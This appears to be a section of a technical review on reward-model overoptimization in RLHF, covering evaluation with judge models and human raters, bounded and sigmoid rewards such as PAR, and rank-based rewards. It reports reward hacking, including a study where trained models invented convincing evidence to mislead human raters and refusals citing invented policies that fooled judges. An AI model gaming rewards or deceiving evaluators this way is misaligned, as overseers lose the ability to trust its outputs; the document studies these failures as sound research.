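Two curves can also cross, as Rafailov and colleagues found when they trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with and without a term that discourages long summaries. The term changed the curve but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. At low KL, the model trained with the term had a lower win rate than the model trained without it. A comparison at a single KL could therefore have favoured either method, depending on the KL chosen.

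Staying close to the starting model did not prevent reliance on length either. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a summary's length predicted the amount by which training had raised its probability. Length predicted this better in models with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length.

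## How much can human judgments, judge models and outside benchmarks settle?

A quality-KL curve is only as reliable as its quality scores, and a gold reward model can share the proxy's mistakes. Researchers therefore also use human judgments, judge models and outside benchmarks. An evaluation of this kind is held out if its prompts, raters and criteria were not used to train the reward model or choose which checkpoint to report.

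Raters whose preferences trained the reward model may approve of the padding the policy has learned to produce. Judging with the criteria used in training carries a similar risk. Using the final test to choose the best checkpoint also inflates that checkpoint's score. Fu and colleagues measured win rates on 256 test prompts at ten checkpoints per method, so each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. If all ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 4.6 points too high on average.

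### Setting up the comparison

In the most direct design, a rater sees two unlabelled responses to the same prompt, one from the policy and one from a fixed opponent such as the starting model, and picks the better one. The researcher repeats this on the same prompts at several checkpoints, before and after the training curve flattens. To test a reward transform, the researcher also needs the same comparisons for a policy trained without it.

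Judge models should compare each pair of responses in both orders. Fu and colleagues gave a response 1 point for a win and half a point for a tie, added the scores from both orders and counted the response with the higher total as the winner. Under this method, a judge that always picks the first response produces a tie. The method removes the advantage of going first but pulls win rates towards 50%. If position decides 30% of the pairs and the policy wins 80% of the rest, the reported win rate is 71%, counting each tie as half a win.

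Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models with about 541,000 judgments in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had test-retest reliability above 0.95, but one favoured a position by 19 percentage points and the other by 12.5. The least affected judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured a position by 0.2 points.

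Human raters shouldn't know which model wrote a response or how long it had trained. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three authors rated 150 responses for harm without seeing the model, the training step or the judge model's score. The judge's ranking of the responses agreed with the human ratings about as well as one author's ranking agreed with those of the other two, but the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than people did. The authors therefore use it to track changes during training and don't rely on its absolute scores.

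### PAR's human study

Fu and colleagues checked one of their judge models, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, against human ratings. Two of the authors each independently judged the same 200 comparisons, taken from across the checkpoints of a PPO run with PAR, their sigmoid method, on the small model Gemma2-2B. Their ratings put the policy's win rate against the starting model at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

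The two authors agreed with each other on 78% of the pairs and with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. Some agreement would happen by chance, because all three usually preferred the policy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.527 between the authors, which implies that p_e was about 53%. It was 0.451 between each author and GPT-5-nano.

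*PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing a judge model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. By that standard, GPT-5-nano did almost as well as a second person. Its kappa is also ordinary for a judge model. Norman and colleagues found kappas from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, a set of response pairs with expert preferences.

This is useful evidence that the judge measures average quality well on PAR's outputs. It can't show whether PAR reduced the divergence between raw score and quality, because the study included no responses from an untransformed run and did not report results by training stage.

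Pooling the checkpoints could hide a drop in quality that the judge scored as an improvement. Suppose half the comparisons came from early checkpoints and half from late ones. People might prefer the policy in 78% of the early pairs and 63% of the late ones, while the judge preferred it in 66% and 71%. The pooled win rates would be 70.5% and 68.5%, close to the real ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pooled figures can't rule it out.

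The raters also developed the method, and they don't mention hiding which response came from the policy. The study covers only one judge model, GPT-5-nano, but DeepSeek-V3 judged the main comparison between PAR and other methods, on a different dataset.

### How many comparisons would it take?

At a win rate near 70%, 200 comparisons give a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. Splitting them evenly across ten checkpoints would leave 20 comparisons per checkpoint and widen the margin to 20 points.

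To detect a fall from win rate p₁ to p₂, the number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

| Fall in win rate | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 |
| 70% to 60% | 350 |
| 70% to 50% | 90 |

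At three minutes each, the 2,740 comparisons for the smallest fall would take 137 hours of human work.

Better designs need fewer comparisons. If both checkpoints answer the same prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the figure in the first row drops to about 690. Comparing the two checkpoints directly reduces the number further. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a checkpoint that beats the starting model 70% of the time should beat one that manages 65% in about 56% of comparisons. Detecting that difference from an even split takes roughly 600 comparisons in total.

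Fu and colleagues could also have split their 200 comparisons, taking 100 from the end of a PAR run and 100 from the end of an untransformed run. This would have tested the transform itself, though only for a large effect, with a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference.

### A test by outside benchmark

In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues used two outside benchmarks to test a method called Dynalize, which leaves the raw score unbounded and subtracts penalties from it:

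$$\text{reward} = \text{raw score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties triggered}$$

Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their raw scores and looks for a bad habit that the high-scoring ones share. It can add one new penalty each time. A smaller model then checks every response against the current list of penalties. In counselling, the penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, and in fiction, one covered plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

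They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task, using a GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. MindEval tested the counselling model in ten-turn conversations with 50 simulated patients, using a scale from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench Creative Writing scored 96 stories from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Training reward | Peak | Step 200 | Average raw score, steps 150–200 |
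|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark scores peaked and then fell while the raw scores kept rising. The penalized policies ended with lower raw scores and higher quality, as one would expect from a method that discourages exploitation. Stopping the baselines early wouldn't have closed the gap, because the penalized policies averaged 3.84 and 60.8 between steps 150 and 200, above the baselines' *best* checkpoints. However, the policies were compared at equal training steps, so the results don't show how quality compares at equal KL divergence. The counselling result also comes from a single run per method.

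Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the counselling reward model itself by adding about 15,000 preference pairs that targeted the bad habits they had found. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new reward model alone still improved on MindEval and then declined, mostly because it developed different bad habits.

But Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 as the judge for both benchmarks. GLM 5.2 also wrote the penalties, so the policy might only have learned to avoid whatever GLM 5.2 scores poorly. To check, they had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rescore the MindEval conversations. The baseline's scores peaked and then declined under both. From steps 150 to 200, the penalized policy led the baseline by 0.46 and 0.64 points under these judges, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2.

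The result therefore doesn't depend on one judge's taste. GLM 5.2 still played the patients in every conversation, however, and no psychologist scored them.

About half of the baseline's fall on MindEval came from the criterion for natural, unformulaic replies, where the judge's score dropped from 3.29 to 2.52. Its score for clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. MindEval weights its five criteria equally, but a patient or a psychologist might weigh these changes differently.

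### What judge models prefer

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with features such as headings and lists. Four strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73–97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average.

Padding an answer to nearly three times its length tended to help it when Llama 3.3 70B or either of two Gemini models was the judge. It made almost no difference with GPT-4o and slightly hurt the answer with Claude Sonnet 4.

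Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no length bias. In all 21 of their judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The two findings may be compatible, because Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, where longer answers also differ in other ways, while Soumik added length without adding content. Padding is closer to what a policy does when it exploits a reward model, so Soumik's result is more relevant here.

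*Rubric Dropout* defends the use of imperfect judges. It scored the same responses every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. The paper argues that a fixed bias would shift a judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. It acknowledges that a judge's errors might change as the policy changes.

A judge's fixed preference can produce errors that grow as the policy changes. Suppose a judge picks markdown over equally good prose 85% of the time, and the opponent always writes prose. If the policy goes from using markdown in 10% of its responses to 90%, its win rate rises from 53.5% to 81.5% without any change in quality.

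This bias could easily hide a real decline, because reward models often encourage lists too. It would also understate the benefit of a transform that works, since a policy that stops overusing lists loses the judge's bonus for them. Removing the formatting from both responses before judging would prevent this. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts statistically for differences in response length.

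### People can be persuaded too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared human approval with correctness on tasks with known answers (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained models with PPO to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Raters had three minutes to check an answer against the story, or ten minutes to check a program, and didn't know whether the response came from the model before or after training.

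Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often raters accepted wrong responses.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent about as much time on these responses as on those from before training, so carelessness doesn't explain the raters' errors.

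Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training setup. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it.

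A rerun of the setting with the general reward model used full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the training reward. When the stories were cut again but the other changes were kept, the model learned little, but exploitation did not return. The missing text alone therefore may not explain the original result.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their case against the programming result is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming effect.

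The original authors respond to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of weak supervision, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

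The raters' errors still matter for evaluation, whatever caused the model to produce such persuasive answers. Human approval is weak evidence of quality when raters can't check a response's claims. Raters comparing late checkpoints should have enough time and access to sources, and some test prompts should have known answers.

### When the measures disagree

Many disagreements between people and judge models are about close pairs. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI caregivers, a judge model's verdict differed from the human majority on 75 of 400 pairs, and people had called a tie in 51 of those. The judge and the human majority picked opposite winners in 6% of all pairs, and the overall ranking of the systems stayed the same.

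How ties are counted can change whether people or judge models appear to favour the trained policy more. In a blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of pairs and the starting model in 8.7%. The majority verdict of four judge models favoured the policy in 63.3% of pairs and the starting model in 13.3%. If ties count as half a win, the policy's win rate is 71% according to people and 75% according to the judges. If ties are left out, it is 85% for people and 83% for the judges.

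Disagreement about whether quality is rising or falling is more serious. The table lists the explanations to check first when the raw score is still rising.

| Gold score | Judge models | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Falling | The gold model shares the reward model's mistakes |
| Rising | Rising | Falling | All the models reward something people dislike or don't value, such as heavy formatting |
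| Falling | Falling | Rising | The responses persuade people without being better, or the models penalize a harmless change |
| Falling | Rising | Rising | The gold model is unreliable on the policy's new kind of response, or it detects errors that the others miss |

The last two rows each have two very different explanations, and counting votes can't show which is right. A researcher needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as an answer key, a working program or an expert with time to check the sources.

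Agreement between judges doesn't prove that their scores are right. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its panel of judge models as a stronger reference than the training judge but not as ground truth, even though the panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders typically agree with one another. Liu and colleagues read their trained models' responses and found that the refusals citing invented policies, which had earned high gold scores, also fooled a different judge model on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark.

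## What have trials of sigmoid and capped rewards found?

Fu and colleagues ran the most extensive trial of a sigmoid reward when they introduced PAR, which they compared with other ways of limiting the reward on the same data. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The main runs made one pass through the data. At ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the policy answered 256 test prompts. The reward model scored these answers, and DeepSeek-V3 compared them with the starting model's answers.

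Fu and colleagues tuned the training settings so that the raw score kept growing, and they used a KL coefficient of only 0.005. These choices make overoptimization likely, which is useful for testing remedies, but a developer trying to avoid overoptimization would probably have gotten better results from the untransformed reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used much higher coefficients with raw scores, though the coefficients aren't strictly comparable because reward models differ in scale.

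### One epoch of PPO

Besides PAR and LSC, the comparison included three transforms that use running statistics, which the code updates as training goes on:

- Meanstd subtracts the running mean of the raw scores and divides by their running standard deviation.
- Clip cuts off raw scores more than one running standard deviation from the running mean.
- Minmax rescales raw scores so that the lowest seen so far becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

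The table shows length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. It also shows scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

| Reward | Win rate after one epoch | MT-Bench after one epoch | Win rate of best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.6 | – |
| Untransformed | 0.1% | 1.9 | 70.5% |
| Meanstd | 0.0% | 1.5 | 69.9% |
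| Clip | 0.0% | 1.3 | 70.6% |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.8 | 72.2% |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 4.9 | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 | 69.4% |

By the end, the policy trained on the untransformed reward had stopped making sense, even though its average raw score had kept rising. When a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence, it wrote about "celestial gardens" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae".

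The runs with untransformed, Meanstd, Clip and LSC rewards all began to lose quality once their raw scores passed about 6. The raw scores in the Minmax and PAR runs stayed below this threshold, which applies only to this reward model. In this experiment, PAR therefore held down the raw score as well as flattening the plotted reward.

Fu and colleagues then trained for a second epoch with PAR, Minmax and WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. The win rates of Minmax and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high. PAR also kept a high win rate through one epoch on a second dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness data.

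### A bound that moves

Clip failed completely even though its reward is bounded above and below at every moment, because the bounds move with the policy's scores. Suppose the running mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2, so the reward can range from −2 to 2. A response with a raw score of 7 earns 2. Later, when the mean has risen to 6, the bounds are 4 and 8, and the same response earns 7. Each rise in the policy's scores raises the upper bound, so the policy can earn more reward by raising its scores again.

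A fixed bound isn't enough either. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid that starts slowly and flattens quickly:

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(3(c - 3)\big)$$

where c is the centred score. Like PAR, it can never exceed 1. But its slope at c = 0 is nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's, and half of its rise comes above c = 3, where PAR already pays 0.95. The policy improved slowly at first and exploited the reward model later. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should grow quickly at first and then level off gradually. The result also suggests that a bounded reward can do harm if its steepest part lies where the reward model is unreliable.

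Fu and colleagues also changed the wording of their other principle. In an abstract listed for the 2025 machine learning conference ICML, they wrote that the reward should be "upper bounded", which LSC satisfies. In the later version they dropped "upper", which rules out LSC because it has no lower limit.

### A stronger KL penalty in disguise?

Minmax is harder to explain, because it rescales scores linearly and so doesn't flatten high ones. It may work by strengthening the KL penalty relative to the reward. If a transform turns one point of raw score into *a* points of reward, training with a KL coefficient of 0.005 has the same optimum as training on raw scores with a coefficient of 0.005/*a*. For a curved transform, *a* is the local slope. The table assumes that the running standard deviation is 2 points and that the lowest and highest scores so far are 20 points apart.

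| Reward | Slope | Equivalent KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 1 | 0.005 |
| Clip, inside its limits | 1 | 0.005 |
| Meanstd | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| LSC, at its reference | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Minmax | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| PAR, centred score 0 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| PAR, centred score 4 | 0.018 | 0.28 |

The standard deviation and range are guesses, but the pattern fits the results well. Training collapsed with the rewards that had the weakest equivalent penalties (untransformed, Clip and Meanstd). Minmax lasted one epoch with a penalty close to 0.1, the value at which Fu and colleagues had found less exploitation without any transform. PAR's equivalent penalty keeps growing as the scores rise, which could be why it lasted through the second epoch.

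LSC saturates much as PAR does, but it measures scores relative to the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, so it saturates later. Its designers also trained it with stronger KL penalties. The penalty of 0.005 used here may have been too weak for it, so its 47.6% is poor evidence against LSC in general.

A direct check would be to train on raw scores with several KL coefficients and compare the best run with PAR. Fu and colleagues didn't search for the coefficient at which training on raw scores would match PAR's final result.

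### The same peak, held for longer

The last column of the results table shows the early-stopped baseline described earlier. Fu and colleagues picked each method's best checkpoint by its win rate on the 256 test prompts, then measured that checkpoint on AlpacaEval's separate prompts. At its best checkpoint, the untransformed run scored 70.5%, nearly the same as PAR's 70.8% at the end of the epoch.

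The best checkpoints from the study's nine training methods had AlpacaEval win rates between 69.0% and 72.2%. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these differences could easily be noise. PAR's best checkpoint also scored lower on AlpacaEval than its final one, which further suggests that the ranking of the methods means little. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't improve peak performance and say its benefit is a longer period in which a developer can stop training safely.

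The equal peaks suggest that PAR didn't raise quality at every KL divergence, since that should have raised its peak too. PAR may instead have made only the decline after the peak less steep, or it may have stopped or slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model. Slowing seems more likely than stopping, since Fu and colleagues expect exploitation to return if training goes on long enough. Comparing the runs at equal KL would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

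They also don't report repeated runs with different random seeds. This matters less for the collapses, which occurred with several different rewards, than for the smaller differences. Ranking PAR above Minmax based on a 4-point difference between single runs would be risky.

The longer window is still useful to developers who can't afford frequent checks, because they would be much safer with PAR than with the untransformed reward. Finding the best checkpoint took up to 5,120 judgments per method from DeepSeek-V3 (256 prompts at ten checkpoints, in both orders), which is affordable with a judge model but would be too expensive with human judges.

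### Smaller gains with GRPO

PAR also prevented collapse with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a critic as PPO does but doesn't clip policy updates. With GRPO, which has no critic, the results were mixed. The table gives win rates as fractions.

| Base model | Untransformed | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fell from 0.68 to 0.52 while the raw score rose | Also fell while the raw score rose, ending near 0.62 |
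| Gemma2-9B | Mild divergence | Mild divergence |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Ended at 0.84 | Ended at 0.81 |
| Gemma2-2B | Slight late fall in both raw score and win rate | Slightly better late in training |

On Llama, PAR left the policy about 10 points ahead but didn't stop the exploitation. On Qwen, the untransformed run finished 3 points ahead.

With 256 test prompts per run, the Llama gap is a little over two standard errors and the Qwen gap is less than one. These standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan found that training can vary much more from seed to seed. The Llama result is therefore encouraging but needs repeating, and the Qwen result is compatible with no difference.

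The Gemma2-2B comparison uses the same base model and dataset as the main PPO experiment. The policy trained on untransformed rewards collapsed with PPO but not with GRPO. So at the settings used, changing the algorithm removed most of the problem that PAR was meant to solve.

### Is a steadier critic the reason?

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's success to its effect on the critic, which is trained to predict the return (the total reward). They argue that large rewards make the return vary more, so the critic learns badly and its errors cause overly aggressive updates. PAR helped most in the two algorithms that have a critic, which fits this explanation.

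Their mathematical support is weak, though. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, they prove that the variance of the return Gₜ satisfies

$$\text{Var}[G_t] \le \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At the paper's discount of 0.999, the theorem's bound on variance is 1,000,000. But the reward model gives a reward only once, at the last token. Ignoring the small KL terms, the variance can't exceed 0.25 for sigmoid rewards between 0 and 1, or 400 for raw scores between −20 and 20. Both are far below the bound, so the theorem doesn't explain why sigmoid rewards would be easier to predict than raw scores. The January 2026 version of the paper lists a discount of 1 for PPO, which the theorem doesn't cover.

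According to a second theorem, the sigmoid gives the policy gradient the lowest variance of any reward whose average for each response equals the sigmoid. Suppose the reward model gives a response a 90% chance of beating the reference. The response could receive a random reward that is 1 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise, or a fixed reward of 0.9. Both have the same average, but the fixed reward removes the randomness. Raw scores, Minmax and hard ceilings don't have the required average, so the theorem doesn't show that the sigmoid is better than any of them.

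Fu and colleagues also plot a lower and steadier critic loss with PAR. The loss is a squared error, so it shrinks whenever the rewards do. A critic that explains 90% of the variance would have a loss of 0.4 on raw scores with a variance of 4, and a loss of 0.004 on sigmoid rewards with a variance of 0.04, without being any better at prediction. The share of variance that each critic explains would be a fairer test.

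Some results are also hard to explain if the critic was the main cause. Meanstd keeps rewards on a moderate scale, and its policy still collapsed, although its moving average may have kept changing the values the critic had to predict. The policy trained on untransformed rewards kept gaining raw score as it deteriorated, whereas a failing critic would more naturally make a policy worse at earning reward. GRPO, which has no critic, produced the same divergence on Llama.

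GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation could also explain the difference between PPO and GRPO. It largely undoes the sigmoid's shrinking of rewards, so PAR may restrain the policy less under GRPO. Comparing PAR with raw scores under RLOO, which has neither a critic nor that division, would help separate the two explanations. If PAR helped a lot there, a steadier critic couldn't be the main reason for the difference.

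### Where the predictions fail

Fu and colleagues computed the win rate that PAR's reward predicts for every method, including those trained on a different reward, and plotted it against the actual win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. For the methods that transform the reward, the actual win rate dropped suddenly once the predicted rate passed about 0.8. PAR mostly avoided the drop because its predicted win rate stayed limited. For methods that altered the reward model itself, such as WARM, the predicted win rate had little relation to the actual one at any level.

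Counting order-dependent verdicts as ties pulls win rates towards 50%, which could explain part of the gap at high values. But it couldn't make win rates fall while the prediction rises.

The 0.8 mark is plausible given the reward model's accuracy. A well-calibrated model that picks the right response in 70% of test pairs is, on average, 70% confident in its choices. If its average prediction for a policy's responses is above 0.8, it is more confident about them than it was on typical test pairs, with no matching evidence that the confidence is justified.

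This supports using PAR's reward as a warning. A developer could start checking quality more often when the average reward approaches 0.8. They would need to retest that threshold for each reward model, since a better one might stay reliable for longer.

### Is a plateau a good time to stop?

Fu and colleagues also recommend stopping when the training reward plateaus. Their PPO runs with PAR offer some support, because the win rate stayed high as the reward curve levelled off and through the second epoch. Stopping at the plateau in such a run would give a good policy, but so would stopping somewhat earlier or later. The rule may therefore work more because the range of good stopping points is wide than because of where the plateau falls.

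Their curves also show the *raw* score on test prompts, so they aren't evidence for stopping training when the sigmoid reward, which a training script usually logs, plateaus.

The timing of such a plateau can be arbitrary, as a simple stopping rule shows. Suppose every response has the same centred score, which starts at 0 and rises at a steady rate. The developer checks every 100 steps and stops when the average sigmoid reward has risen by less than 0.01 since the last check.

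| Rise in centred score per 100 steps | Step at which reward passes 0.8 | Step at which the rule stops training | Centred score at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 280 | 900 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 140 | 600 | 6 |
| 2 | 70 | 400 | 8 |

The raw score doesn't level off in any of these runs. Although all three use the same reward model and transform, the rule stops them at very different scores, and the fastest run gets furthest into saturation. Quality might peak before or after any of these stopping points. If this reward model also became unreliable at 0.8, all three runs would continue for hundreds of steps past that point.

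A developer who sets a hard ceiling on the reward in effect also sets where the training curve levels off. It will level off at the best policy only if the ceiling happens to be in the right place.

### Trials by other researchers

*GEOALIGN* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared PAR with a method that replaces responses that seem to pull training in an unusual direction. The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using the public reward model ArmoRM. Another model, Qwen-MAX, rated the final policies from 0 to 1.

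| Model | Before RL | GRPO | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.431 | 0.835 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.447 | 0.867 | 0.876 |

PAR scored slightly higher on both models, mostly because of gains in harmlessness. But ArmoRM's scores are so small that the sigmoid may have had almost no effect. During plain GRPO training of the smaller model, the average raw score rose only from about 0.051 to 0.084. For a centred score of 0.03, the sigmoid gives a reward of 0.5075, and so does a straight line with the same slope at zero. Even for a score of 0.3, the sigmoid gives 0.574 and the line gives 0.575. Unless Zhou and colleagues enlarged the scores first, their version of PAR was almost exactly linear, and GRPO's normalization cancels a linear change.

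If so, the small gains are mostly variation between training runs. The raw scores fit this reading, since the smaller model finished at 0.0841 with PAR and 0.0839 without it. That gap of 0.0002 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0003 that Zhou and colleagues found among three plain GRPO runs at step 100. They didn't repeat the PAR runs.

The mathematics experiments with PAR incidentally show how much accuracy varies by chance. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, and the sigmoid turns these into two other values. GRPO's normalization then gives the same advantages as before, so PAR should have made no difference. Average accuracy was 39.3% with PAR and 39.8% without it on the smaller model, and 55.0% with PAR and 54.8% without it on the larger one. Gaps of up to half a point can therefore appear in this setup even when the transform has no effect on the advantages.

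The trial also shows a practical weakness of PAR. Its sigmoid is designed for raw scores on the Bradley-Terry scale, so scores from a reward model on another scale must be rescaled first. Otherwise, the sigmoid may never saturate because the scores are too small, which leaves the reward effectively uncapped, or it may saturate almost at once because they are too large.

There is less evidence on hard ceilings. In the PPO runs of Fu and colleagues, a lower ceiling on the raw score reduced exploitation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a ceiling without training the policy, using a reward model to steer a language model's choice of words as it writes. The ceiling again reduced exploitation, but the results were sometimes worse than with no ceiling.

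Responses above the ceiling all get the same reward, so the model's choice among them depends only on how likely it already was to write each one. A ceiling helps if the highest scores come from exploits, but it discards useful information if they come from much better answers. In the same experiments, a threshold chosen separately for each prompt worked better than a fixed ceiling.

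## What have trials of rank and win-rate rewards found?

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, a rank-based reward made the raw score rise faster, even though this kind of reward does not depend on how large a response's lead is. A response that beats the rest of its group by 50 points earns no more than one that beats them by half a point.

### Ranking sped up training

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to summarize posts, chat and follow instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The ranked and GRPO runs used the same reward models and learning rate. For summaries and chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the two policies' responses, shown in random order, on five criteria, and the response that was better on most of them won.

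The ranked policies had higher raw scores throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. When GPT-5 compared their responses with GRPO's at equal training steps, their win rates were between 0.46 and 0.62, and about four-fifths of the 168 published win rates were above 0.5. The average ranged from 0.57 for the 8B model's summaries to 0.51 for the 1.7B model's chat responses. The confidence intervals come from sampling responses several times, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

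For instruction following, a program checked whether the 1.7B model obeyed explicit constraints, such as a ban on commas. The best checkpoint trained with rank rewards scored higher than the best GRPO checkpoint at every sampling temperature, and it came earlier in training. This is better evidence than the win rates because it used no judge model and compared each method's best checkpoint. But if GRPO was still improving when training stopped, a longer run might have caught up.

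### Why the ranked policies moved faster

Part of the speed may come from the size of the updates. Leaving out clipping and the KL term, the gradient for one prompt is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i X_i$$

where Xᵢ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response i more likely. Each Xᵢ contains some noise. If the noise in different responses is uncorrelated and has the same expected squared size σ², then

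$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \text{noise in } g \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i^2$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation fixes the mean squared advantage at 1. The rank advantages are 2 − kΔ, where k runs from 0 to G − 1 and Δ is 4/(G − 1). The variance of the whole numbers from 0 to G − 1 is (G² − 1)/12, so the mean squared rank advantage is

$$\frac{16}{(G-1)^2}\cdot\frac{G^2-1}{12} = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

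This is also the ratio of squared gradient noise between the two methods. It is 4 for groups of two, 1.71 for the groups of eight used here, and close to 1.33 for very large groups.

The ratio exceeds 1 because Choi and colleagues chose to run the advantages from 2 to −2, not because of ranking itself. In a group of eight, rank-based advantages running from 1.53 to −1.53 would have the same mean square as GRPO's.

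For a small update with learning rate η, the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one is about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} F g$$

where F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the policy's outputs are to each parameter. Advantages that are 1.31 times larger (the square root of 1.71) therefore produce about 1.71 times as much KL per step. Choi and colleagues use this to explain why KL grew faster in their ranked runs. The argument suits plain gradient steps better than Adam, which largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. Under Adam, the larger advantages would mainly weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

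They also argue that ranks are safer for large groups, because their upper bound on the gradient stays fixed for ranks but grows with group size for GRPO. The GRPO bound grows because they derive it from the largest advantage in the group. GRPO's advantages have a mean square of 1, so their average size can't exceed 1. If no Xᵢ is longer than C, GRPO's gradient is therefore never longer than C, whatever the group size.

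### Faster, or harder to exploit?

After the same number of training steps, the policy trained on rank rewards has usually moved further from the starting model. While quality is still rising with KL distance, the policy that has moved further looks better, even if both have the same quality at any given KL. A win rate measured at equal steps therefore can't separate training efficiency from resistance to exploitation.

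Training methods that raise reward faster can be less robust to exploitation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on a deliberately exploitable reward. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, but GRPO was far more robust to exploitation.

In one of the ranked runs, the advantage over GRPO looks like an early lead that GRPO later closed. For the 4B model's summaries, the win rate against GRPO averaged 0.57 over the first 30% of training and 0.50 over the last 30%. For the same model's chat responses, it rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.54.

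Choi and colleagues set a KL budget, but it didn't hold the two methods to the same KL. They measured the KL that the 1.7B model reached in 500 steps, then stopped the larger models once the ranked policy had reached that value. GRPO trained for the same number of steps, so its KL was probably lower.

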